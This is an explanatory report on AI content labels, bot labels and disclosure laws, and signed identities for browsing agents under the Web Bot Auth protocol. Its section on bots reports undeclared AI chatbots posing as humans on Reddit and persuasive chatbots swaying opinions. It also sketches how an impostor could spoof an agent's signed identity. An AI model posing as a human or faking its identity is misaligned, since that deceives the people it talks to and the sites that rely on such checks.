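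Journalists can use such explanations well. Google sensibly tested its detector with journalists and researchers for more than a year before opening it to everyone. A fact-checker starts with a doubtful file, has time to run several tests and knows that one clean result settles little. For video and audio, the detector also identifies which segments carry the watermark, which is useful to an investigator but too much detail for someone scrolling through a feed.

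Browsers could still give ordinary readers a default check by looking for Content Credentials automatically on the reader's computer, while running watermark checks only on demand. Platforms are better placed to run the watermark checks, since they already have the files and need to test each upload only once. In May, Google launched a detection service for businesses that could do this, offering it first to a small group of trusted partners. It suggested using the service to sort feeds and label synthetic media.

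## Whether people notice, understand and act on labels

Even if a platform tests every upload and labels what it finds, people still have to notice, understand and act on the labels. In most experiments, AI labels make people somewhat more doubtful about what they see. But the doubt often extends to true claims, and people's behaviour changes less than their beliefs.

### Noticing a label

Some labels are hard to find. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an audit from June 2025, reported that Instagram's website showed no AI labels and that its app often hid them behind a second click. On TikTok, creators' own disclosures were often buried in long lists of hashtags. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, by August 2026 the labels on four large platforms looked similar on phones and on the web, but their placement and whether users could click on them still varied.

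People also overlook labels that are clearly visible. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph and others saw a closely matched AI picture, either with or without a line underneath naming the source. Readers spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page, and later had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

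Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47 per cent said AI had made it. Adding the photographer's name and agency lowered this only to 43 per cent. Of those who saw the AI picture without a label, 46 per cent said AI had made it, so readers couldn't tell the two apart by looking. Only a label on the AI picture made a significant difference to how many people recognised it as AI.

Adena and colleagues think many readers didn't pay attention to the labels. That is likely, but the question allowed only yes or no, so some wrong answers were presumably guesses. Other readers may have seen the credit without realising that a photographer's name meant a person had taken the picture.

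Some labels register with far more people than this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message they were about to read, and 95 per cent of them believed it. Presentation probably explains the difference, since a statement about who wrote a message is harder to miss than small print under a picture.

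Neither experiment shows how often people read labels while scrolling on their own phones, and good field data on this seem to be lacking. Meta's hundreds of millions of labelled items appeared in front of users, but those users may not have read the labels.

### What people take a label to mean

A label's wording affects what people infer about the intentions of the content's creator. In a 2023 experiment by Epstein and colleagues, people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that differed in tone, colour, position and detail. All ten led people to believe AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) summarise both studies in *That's another doom I haven't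 thought about*.

*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that ambiguous labels made people more likely to avoid the information. Its two experiments involved 760 people using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Meta's switch to the vaguer label "AI info" may have had the same effect.

More detail can help people understand a label without changing what they do. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They considered the detailed labels more transparent but were no more or less likely to engage with the images. The subject mattered more than the level of detail, and participants trusted and engaged with low-stakes images more.

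The reason a publisher gives for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images if the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than if it said it was saving money. Even with the privacy explanation, people trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

### Showing people the full record

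A Content Credential can give readers far more information than a two-word label, but also more to misunderstand. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested this with 595 people in the US and UK. Participants looked at pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed and rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with the claim attached to it. They then saw the same feed with an icon on each item that opened a panel showing the item's history, and rated everything again. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, which helped develop C2PA.

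The records worked best when they showed that someone had combined several pictures to deceive people. Agreement with the false claims attached to these composites fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points, a large change compared with those in most label experiments.

The researchers also gave some participants a feed in which certain records were incomplete or invalid. The table shows how much agreement with the attached claims changed in that feed.

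| Record | Honest media | Deceptive media |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Normal records moved people slightly towards the truth for both honest and deceptive media. But an invalid record lowered belief in honest media about twice as much as it lowered belief in deceptive media. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Readers will therefore probably treat an unaltered photograph with an expired certificate as a fake.

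The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. All participants saw the records in the second round, so the design can't separate the effect of the records from the effect of rating the same items twice. Each picture also had the same kind of record for everyone who saw the mixed feed, so some of the difference between the rows may be due to the pictures.

Changing the icon's design and the record's name made no significant difference. Participants asked for ways to judge an item at a glance, but people have to open the panel and read it.

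Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. They worry about "reversal" attacks, in which someone manipulates the signals so that real content looks synthetic or synthetic content looks real. They also suggest showing where in a picture an edit occurred. If someone used AI to remove a litter bin from a photograph of a flood, a reader could see that the water had not been edited.

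### Belief in true and false claims

The best evidence that labels reduce belief in misleading AI images comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

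All the labels reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. "Manipulated" had about twice the effect, at 0.27. The second experiment tested combinations, and a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

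These experiments included only false claims with AI images, so they can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. A label that made people doubt every claim, true or false, would have produced the same results.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the US and EU, showing each person 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a real photograph or AI image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

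Participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims with AI images when the image had a label, and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Participants treated the label as evidence about whether a claim was true, but it wasn't, because half the claims with AI images were true.

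Overall, people in the groups with labels were slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. For someone with no general tendency to say "true" or "false", the difference is equivalent to getting about 58 per cent of answers right instead of 59. The result is only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm. It is much better evidence against the researchers' hope that labels would make people think harder about claims in general.

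Participants also misjudged how accurate the labels were. In the group where every label was correct, 67 per cent said they had noticed AI images without labels, and 49 per cent thought some real photographs had been labelled by mistake. The questions themselves may have suggested these errors to them. Even so, three-quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two other experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels again lowered belief in the posts, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi found that labels had the same effect on headlines because people assumed that AI had written the whole text.

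Some findings conflict. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels convinced people that humans had been less involved in making an image but didn't change how truthful they thought it was. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and reduced trust in correct information. The drop in trust fits the other results, but the increased credibility of misinformation is unusual.

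Differences in the samples may explain some of this. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) points out that most earlier studies used volunteers from online panels, who may react differently from the general public. Its experiment used a randomly selected sample of UK adults and showed half of them a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

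The effect of a label probably also depends on the type of claim. If a post's only evidence for a flood is a picture, learning that AI made the picture is a good reason to doubt that the flood happened. The label is almost irrelevant if the post uses an AI picture to illustrate a flood that has been widely reported. Experiments that mix the two kinds of post in different proportions can easily get different results.

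### Persuasion

AI labels do little to weaken a written argument. Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how far they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their opinion again. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

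The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who knew that AI had written the message changed their minds about as much as people who had no information about the author, with a difference of 0.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be.

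These conditions favoured AI. The label described the model as an expert, which is more flattering than a platform's label would be, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. They also chose topics that few people had firm views on. A plainer label on a dubious message might have had more effect.

It makes sense that labels affect pictures more than arguments. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, so its origin matters. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so readers who ignored the label weren't necessarily making a mistake.

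*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using deepfake videos of people confessing to crimes or moral wrongs. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake still used the confession when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning.

Political deepfakes can have a similar effect. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which such videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. A label under a video may therefore correct what people believe about its origin but leave much of the impression it made.

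### Sharing, liking and subscribing

Labels generally affect people's beliefs more than their stated intentions. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels as a whole reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing a post by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and of liking it by 0.17 and 0.09. They had no significant effect on commenting. Labels that only identified the image as AI-generated made little difference to any of these. People share posts for many reasons, such as finding them funny, so they may still want to share a post they find less credible.

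A platform that wants to slow the spread of misleading pictures would therefore do better with a label that warns people they could be misled. But someone then has to judge which pictures are misleading, and a watermark detector can't do that.

The evidence on engagement is inconsistent. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels had no significant effect on willingness to share a message, and Gamage and colleagues found that none of their ten label designs significantly affected engagement. But in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels made people less willing to share posts, including true ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 in which engagement with AI-labelled content declined, and they warn that this could discourage creators from labelling their work.

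Politicians have a similar reason to avoid labels. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that in tests at New York University, AI labels hurt the candidates who had used AI.

Most of these studies asked people what they would do. Adena and colleagues measured something closer to real behaviour by offering readers a weekly newsletter from The Conversation, the outlet that had published the article. Of the readers shown the real, uncredited photograph, 36.5 per cent signed up, compared with between 37.0 and 39.3 per cent in the other three groups. Neither the AI picture nor the labels had a significant effect.

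The researchers go further and argue that beliefs about the picture drove demand. Using an AI picture lowered sign-ups by about ten percentage points among readers who identified the picture's origin correctly, and raised them by about ten among those who got it wrong. These results are the same association counted twice, because both compare people who thought the picture was AI with people who thought it was real, and the first group signed up less.

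That association doesn't show which came first. Readers answered the question about the picture after deciding on the newsletter, so those who disliked the article may have been more likely to call its picture fake. The reliable finding is that labels barely changed how many people signed up.

### The implied authenticity effect

Labels can also affect how people judge items that don't have them. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines had fact-check warnings, people became more likely to believe the headlines without them, presumably because they assumed that fact-checkers had approved the rest. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

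Warnings on some headlines slightly increased belief in the headlines without them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that on a scale from 0 to 1, warnings in the first experiment reduced belief in the headlines that had them by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, about a third as much. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects, but the ratio stayed similar. Adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the increase in belief in headlines without warnings, since a headline with no label then no longer looked approved. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that explaining the labelling policy to participants didn't remove it.

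The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which people become more likely to think an unlabelled picture is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and rated whether the event in the picture had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

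Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). Unlike in the American experiments, the harsher wording worked no better than the milder wording. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labeled ones.

It is less clear that this did harm. When the researchers analysed the unlabelled pictures separately, trust in real photographs rose by a statistically significant 0.024, while the 0.011 rise for AI images was not significant. More trust in real photographs is a benefit. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two increases differed.

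Even if unlabelled AI images gained the full 0.019, labelling would still reduce overall belief in AI images once a platform labelled more than about 17 per cent of them:

0.019 / (0.091 + 0.019) = 0.17

This assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But the 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky topics is well above that threshold.

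Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. The 11,044-person study also found that labelling only some AI images made the others seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. *It Works When It Works* reports a total effect close to zero and attributes this to two opposing reactions. Seeing labelled AI images led people to infer that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but it also made them more suspicious in general.

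An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that this suspicion can be strong. People trusted human-written Airbnb profiles less if they believed AI had written them, but only when they thought they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Whether labels mainly reassure people or make them suspicious probably depends on how many labels they see and what they are told about them. With effects this small, chance could also explain much of the disagreement.

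In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, such as misleading captions. More accurate AI labels might not fix this, because participants' accuracy on these claims didn't differ significantly between those who saw only correct labels and those who saw some wrong ones.

### What a missing label means

When a platform labels AI content, people are right to trust an unlabelled picture a little more, but how much more depends on how much of that content the platform catches. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 30 per cent of those and no real ones. It labels 90 pictures, and 210 of the remaining 910, or 23 per cent, are AI-made, compared with 30 per cent of the whole feed.

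If *p* is the share of items that are AI-made and *r* is the share of those that get a label, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is:

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

| AI items that get a label | AI items without a label | All items without a label | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 30% | 210 | 910 | 23% |
| 61% | 117 | 817 | 14% |
| 95% | 15 | 715 | 2% |

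If 30 per cent of AI-made pictures are labelled, a careful reader should hardly change their mind about an unlabelled picture, since the chance that AI made it falls only from 30 to 23 per cent. If 61 per cent are labelled, the rate in the September upload tests, that chance is about half what it would be without labels. Labelling has to be nearly complete before a missing label is good evidence that AI did not make the picture.

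By this standard, there is little sign in the German experiment that labels made people trust unlabelled pictures too much. Half of the twelve pictures each participant saw were AI-made, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones were. Someone who knew this would have lowered the chance that an unlabelled picture was AI-made from 50 to 33 per cent. The participants' ratings moved by about two points on the equivalent of a 100-point scale, although they didn't know the proportions and their ratings weren't exactly probabilities.

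The calculation treats every AI item as equally likely to get a label, but hoaxes are less likely to get one because their makers can remove or avoid the signals. Even at 95 per cent labelling, the 15 unlabelled AI items could all be hoaxes, while most of the 285 labelled ones are harmless. A reader who sees an unlabelled picture of a flood from an unknown account should therefore put the chance of a fake well above the average for the feed.

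## Bot labels and the identity of automated accounts and agents

A missing label is even less informative on an account than on a picture. A platform can test a picture for a watermark or a signed credential, but an account usually has a bot label only because its operator chose to add one. Ordinary websites have a similar problem with AI agents that browse and shop, since any program can give a false name, but there is now a way to check the names that agents give.

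### Labels that operators apply

X requires automated accounts to carry a label. When the company, then called Twitter, introduced the label in 2022, it said it would not audit labeled accounts and would rely on reports of rule-breaking, according to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots*. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires developers to use only the official programming interface, where X can see that software is posting. X gets no such notice from a bot that operates the website through a browser, as a person would.

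*Labels*, in the documentation for Bluesky's underlying protocol, atproto, explains that an account can embed a label in its own records and that other people can issue separate signed labels about it. The signature shows who issued a label, but the issuer may still be wrong about whether software runs the account.

In March 2026, Reddit introduced a system in which permitted bots carry an [App] label and developers can register their bots to receive it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he wanted users to know whether they are talking to a person, as Social Media Today reported. But unregistered bots don't have the label, so an account without it isn't necessarily a person.

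Auditors would learn more from testing unlabelled accounts than labelled ones, because hardly anybody has a reason to pose as a bot. The operator of a storm-warning bot loses nothing by labelling it, but labelling fifty automated accounts that pose as local voters would defeat their purpose. Even researchers have left bots unlabelled. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post on a University of Zurich project that put undeclared AI chatbots on Reddit to study whether AI could reduce polarisation in debates about values. People would presumably have behaved differently if they had known they were arguing with software.

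### The Notre Dame test and later ones

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by a team led from the University of Notre Dame to run undeclared bots on eight platforms. The team created each account by hand, completing any tests meant to keep software out. A script then opened a browser, logged in and posted material from OpenAI's GPT-4o or its image generator, DALL·E 3. Almost every post was the word "test". The team looked for flags and removals from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

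| Platform | Relevant rule in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X | Automation only through the official interface | Bot posted, no action |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves and their owner | Bot posted, no action |
| Reddit | Mostly left to individual forums | Bot posted in the team's own forum, breaking no rule |
| Facebook | No accounts run by scripts | Three suspensions, then bot posted |
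| Instagram | Same as Facebook | Three suspensions, then bot posted |
| Threads | Same as Facebook | Lost access with the three Instagram accounts, then bot posted after a phone check |
| TikTok | No bots, and realistic AI content needs a label | Repeated tests for human users, then bot posted an unlabelled video |
| LinkedIn | No bots | Bot posted at the first attempt |

Radivojevic and colleagues tested bots on eight platforms. Meta stopped six of their eight attempts on Facebook and Instagram, and the researchers suspect it detected those accounts because of their frequent logins. Their conclusion that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots is too harsh on Meta. It is also odd for Reddit, where the bot hadn't broken any rule.

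The Mastodon result is the most relevant to labels because Mastodon's rules required the bot to declare itself. But moderators would have had to recognise a bot from a post containing one harmless word. The study had one successful account per platform, and none interacted with other users, so it can't show how often platforms catch bots that argue, advertise or follow people. It does show that a patient operator could get a bot past the platforms. The researchers estimated that somebody could repeat the process about a hundred times with a few hours' work.

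This was more than two years ago, and later tests had different results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the researchers' bots towards the end of their study and 15 more afterwards. In some countries, including Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. These bots watched videos, and some liked posts or followed accounts, so TikTok had more behaviour to analyse than a single post.

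For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers bought fake engagement on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They paid about €252 for more than 100,000 likes, views and similar actions from over 30,000 fake accounts, or about a quarter of a cent per action. Four weeks later, according to PPC Land, X had removed 82 per cent of the fake accounts used there, YouTube and Bluesky 55 per cent each, Facebook 39 per cent and Instagram 22 per cent.

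X therefore did much better than Meta in this test, the reverse of the Notre Dame result. Neither test supports a general ranking of the platforms, because the accounts were very different. One team ran a few bots itself, and the other paid commercial sellers. Even X's removals may have come too late to stop people seeing the fake engagement.

Platforms have since put more effort into finding unlabelled bots. In July, The News International reported that X had removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts (*X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026), though the number doesn't show what share of such accounts X found. In October, X began asking suspect accounts to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a human is present, according to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). Reddit's March policy also included human verification for selected accounts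 (PPC Land, 2026), which Reddit plans to do without asking for people's real-world identities.

These checks are more useful than auditing labels because they examine the accounts that might be deceptive. But a person could pass a liveness check and then hand the account back to software, so a pass shows only that someone was there at the time.

### Laws that require bots and chatbots to identify themselves

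California's bot disclosure law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, was the first in any US state. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if they intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The aim must also be to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote.

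A bot that posed as a human shop assistant but described the goods accurately would therefore probably be legal. A bot that spread lies about a flood without trying to sell anything or win votes would probably be legal too. The law firm Cooley points out that a clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the person using the bot from liability under this law, but not necessarily under others.

The law exempts companies that provide online platforms, according to Mondaq, so X doesn't have to look for undeclared bots or check the ones that declare themselves.

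Enforcement is weak too. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), warned before the law took effect that the intent requirement would make violations harder to prove. The law gives individuals no right to sue and sets no penalties. The firm expected California's attorney general to use the state's Unfair Competition Law instead, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. More than seven years later, no well-known cases exist of anyone being penalised for breaking the bot law. A bill to amend it, California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

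Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure that people know they are interacting with AI. Regulators don't have to prove an intention to deceive, and the duty applies beyond sales and elections. But it is easiest to enforce against a company with a chatbot in its own app, and hardest against an anonymous social media account that nobody has identified as a bot.

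Few measurements of compliance have been published. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company's audit of its own chatbot, which took about two hours including the paperwork. The team concluded that the company already complied because the feature's name resembled that of a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon appeared beside the name, and an opening message warned users that AI can make mistakes. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a self-audit is weak evidence, and one chatbot can't show how common compliance is.

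Some US states have also passed laws aimed at chatbots. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, requires periodic notices that the chatbot is not human, and Utah passed a disclosure requirement the same year. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes both laws and says it isn't clear how effective California's safeguards will be. There don't seem to be any published compliance rates for either law. An outsider could measure compliance fairly easily by opening accounts, chatting for several hours and counting the notices.

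Even if every bot complied with disclosure rules, the labels might change little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared how much a persuasive chatbot shifted people's opinions after they saw no disclosure, a prominent notice that it was an AI, or the same notice plus an explanation of its persuasive aim and instructions. The chatbot shifted opinions by 13.1 points with the AI notice alone, practically the same as with no disclosure, and by 6.3 points with the fuller explanation.

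This fits with what Gallegos and colleagues found for written messages. People who open a chatbot may already assume it is an AI, so a notice gives them no new information, whereas the chatbot's instructions might surprise them. But the instructions in the experiment were genuine, and an ordinary user cannot check whether a company has disclosed the real ones.

### Agents that browse and buy

AI agents now visit websites on people's behalf to compare products, fill in forms and sometimes pay. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that Meta and OpenAI sent 89 per cent of the agent requests that the bot-detection company HUMAN Security saw in October. Meta's personal agent, Muse, alone accounted for 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of all agent requests went to product and search pages.

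Websites have traditionally identified visiting software by its user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the program. The crawler that collects pages for Google's search engine includes the name "Googlebot", but any program can copy that name. Gary Illyes of Google estimated that he could write a fake Googlebot in about 30 seconds, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*.

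Sites can check the visitor's internet address instead. Google, Apple, Microsoft's Bing and OpenAI publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can see whether a supposed Googlebot comes from one of Google's addresses. It can also look up the domain name registered for an address, then check that the name belongs to Google and leads back to the same address.

These methods work well for large crawlers with stable addresses, but less well for agents on rented cloud servers, where many customers share addresses and the cloud company reassigns them. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

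### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that identifies bots by a digital signature instead of a name that other bots can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Sandor Major works at Google.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to buy a kettle. The company that runs the agent has already created a private key and published the matching public key at a fixed address on its website. Before requesting the shop's kettle page, the agent uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, the public key's web address, and details that include when the signature was made and when it expires. It then sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the public key's address.

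The shop's software then fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests. Until the software has connected the key with the address, the address is only a claim, and Meunier and Major forbid sites from basing any policy on it.

Sites also have to look up the key and the address as a pair. Otherwise an impostor could get a site to store a key from the impostor's own website, then sign a request with that key while giving OpenAI's address. The site would recognise the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI.

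If the signature passes, the shop can let the agent buy the kettle, limit how many pages it requests or block it. An intermediary such as Cloudflare can also check signatures for many sites, which makes Web Bot Auth suitable as a default check.

### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using the protocol well before it was close to becoming a standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted it as a draft only on 1 September 2026. The table draws on Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) and Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

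| Company | Role | Extent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | Requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Amazon | Signs | Browser traffic from its Bedrock AgentCore service, by default |
| Google | Signs | Some requests from its Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Meta | Signs | A small number of requests from Muse and a search crawler, since about 12 October |
| Cloudflare | Checks | Across its network, for operators that have registered their keys |
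| Vercel and Akamai | Check | In production |
| DataDome | Checks | For its customers, including requests from Meta |

Meta started signing its requests without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-protection vendor DataDome, noticed the signatures in its traffic. He said sites still needed other detection methods because so few of Meta's requests were signed. Since Muse sent more than half of the agent requests that HUMAN saw that month, a large share of agent traffic was probably still unsigned.

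Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as extra evidence. That is sensible while Google signs only some of its own requests, because a shop that required signatures now would turn away many genuine agents.

Many sites may not be checking visitors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3 per cent let all ten through. DataDome has an interest in finding poor protection, and some of those sites may not mind bots. But a site that doesn't act on automated visits gains little when those visits are signed.

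### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the request, and that the owner of a particular web address vouches for the key. Meunier and Major say that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures, then register another domain if sites block the first.

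A shop selling a kettle through an AI agent wants to know whether the customer agreed to this purchase at this price, as well as which agent is buying. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, treats the agent's identity and the customer's permission as separate checks. In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare acknowledges that sites see the intermediary and lose sight of the user behind it. Visa and Mastercard are working on this problem and have built systems for agents' purchases on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth.

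A signature may not even show that the agent meant to request a given page. The protocol requires the signature to cover either the site's domain name or the full web address. If it covers only the domain name, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for other pages on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The shorter limit is much safer, especially since Cloudflare doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

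Operators also have no way to revoke a stolen key. They can only remove it from the published list, and each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy expires. With a storage time of one day, as in Meunier and Major's example, a thief could use the key for up to a day. That is still shorter than the months for which validators kept accepting Nikon's revoked certificates.

### Privacy and gatekeeping

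Signing makes agents easier to track, and if each user had a separate key, websites could follow that person from one site to another. Meunier and Major reply that keys should represent a company, role or service rather than an individual, and that agents meant to stay anonymous shouldn't use the protocol. Their reply is convincing for an agent like Muse if Meta uses the same key for millions of people. It is less convincing for services that give each customer a key, as Amazon plans to do, although the key of a business with many users would reveal less about any one of them than an individual's key would about its owner.

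Gatekeeping is a more serious worry. Cloudflare proposed the protocol, checks signatures for many websites and requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified. On the same day in July 2025, it added signatures to its verification programme and launched a trial system for charging crawlers. Even if a small developer signs every request correctly, many sites could still block its agent until Cloudflare approves it.

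Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no prior relationship. Anyone with a website can publish a key, which is much cheaper than buying dedicated internet addresses. They also write that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or evading anything, and that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. This answers the objection to the protocol itself, but Cloudflare or anyone else can still require registration for entry.

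Loosemore recommends a stricter rule for software that declares itself: "No signature, no entry." But he recognises that some agents work inside the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer, so a shop may not know to apply the rule. For those cases he recommends limiting the action, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, or a way to undo the purchase. A spending cap could stop an unsigned agent's order for forty kettles without the shop having to work out whether a person or a program had placed it.

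## Model cards and who tests their claims

A website can check an agent's signature with one short program, but a model card may contain dozens of claims that need different tests. A clinic manager who wants a model to summarise patients' notes can confirm the model's size in a minute if its files are public. To confirm its accuracy, the manager needs a test set and someone who can run it. Only the developer knows for certain what data the model was trained on.

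### What each claim takes to test

| Claim | What a checker needs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The model's public files | Very little |
| Licence | The public files, plus the licences of any earlier model and data the developer used | Whether the developer had the right to offer that licence |
| Benchmark score | The same version of the model, the same questions and settings, and enough computing power | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
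| Training data | The developer's records | Data missing from the records |
| Internal safety tests | The developer's results and staff, and sometimes unreleased models | Anything the developer withholds |

The table describes models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. People use Claude and ChatGPT over the internet without access to the weights, so they can't confirm even the models' size. They can rerun a benchmark, but only on the version the company is running that day.

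Licences are hard to check because many developers start from somebody else's model and train it further, and the original licence may restrict what they can do with the result. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes earlier research by Pepe and colleagues on possible conflicts between the licences of models from Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, and the software projects that use those models. A manager who reads only the licence on the model card wouldn't find such a conflict.

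Rerunning a benchmark also requires details that a card may omit, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question. A model will usually score higher with five attempts than with one, so two honest testers can report different scores for the same weights.

### What developers write and what they leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a large early study of model cards, examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Of these, 32,111 had a card. The paper reports this share as 44.2 per cent, but its counts give 42.8 per cent. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

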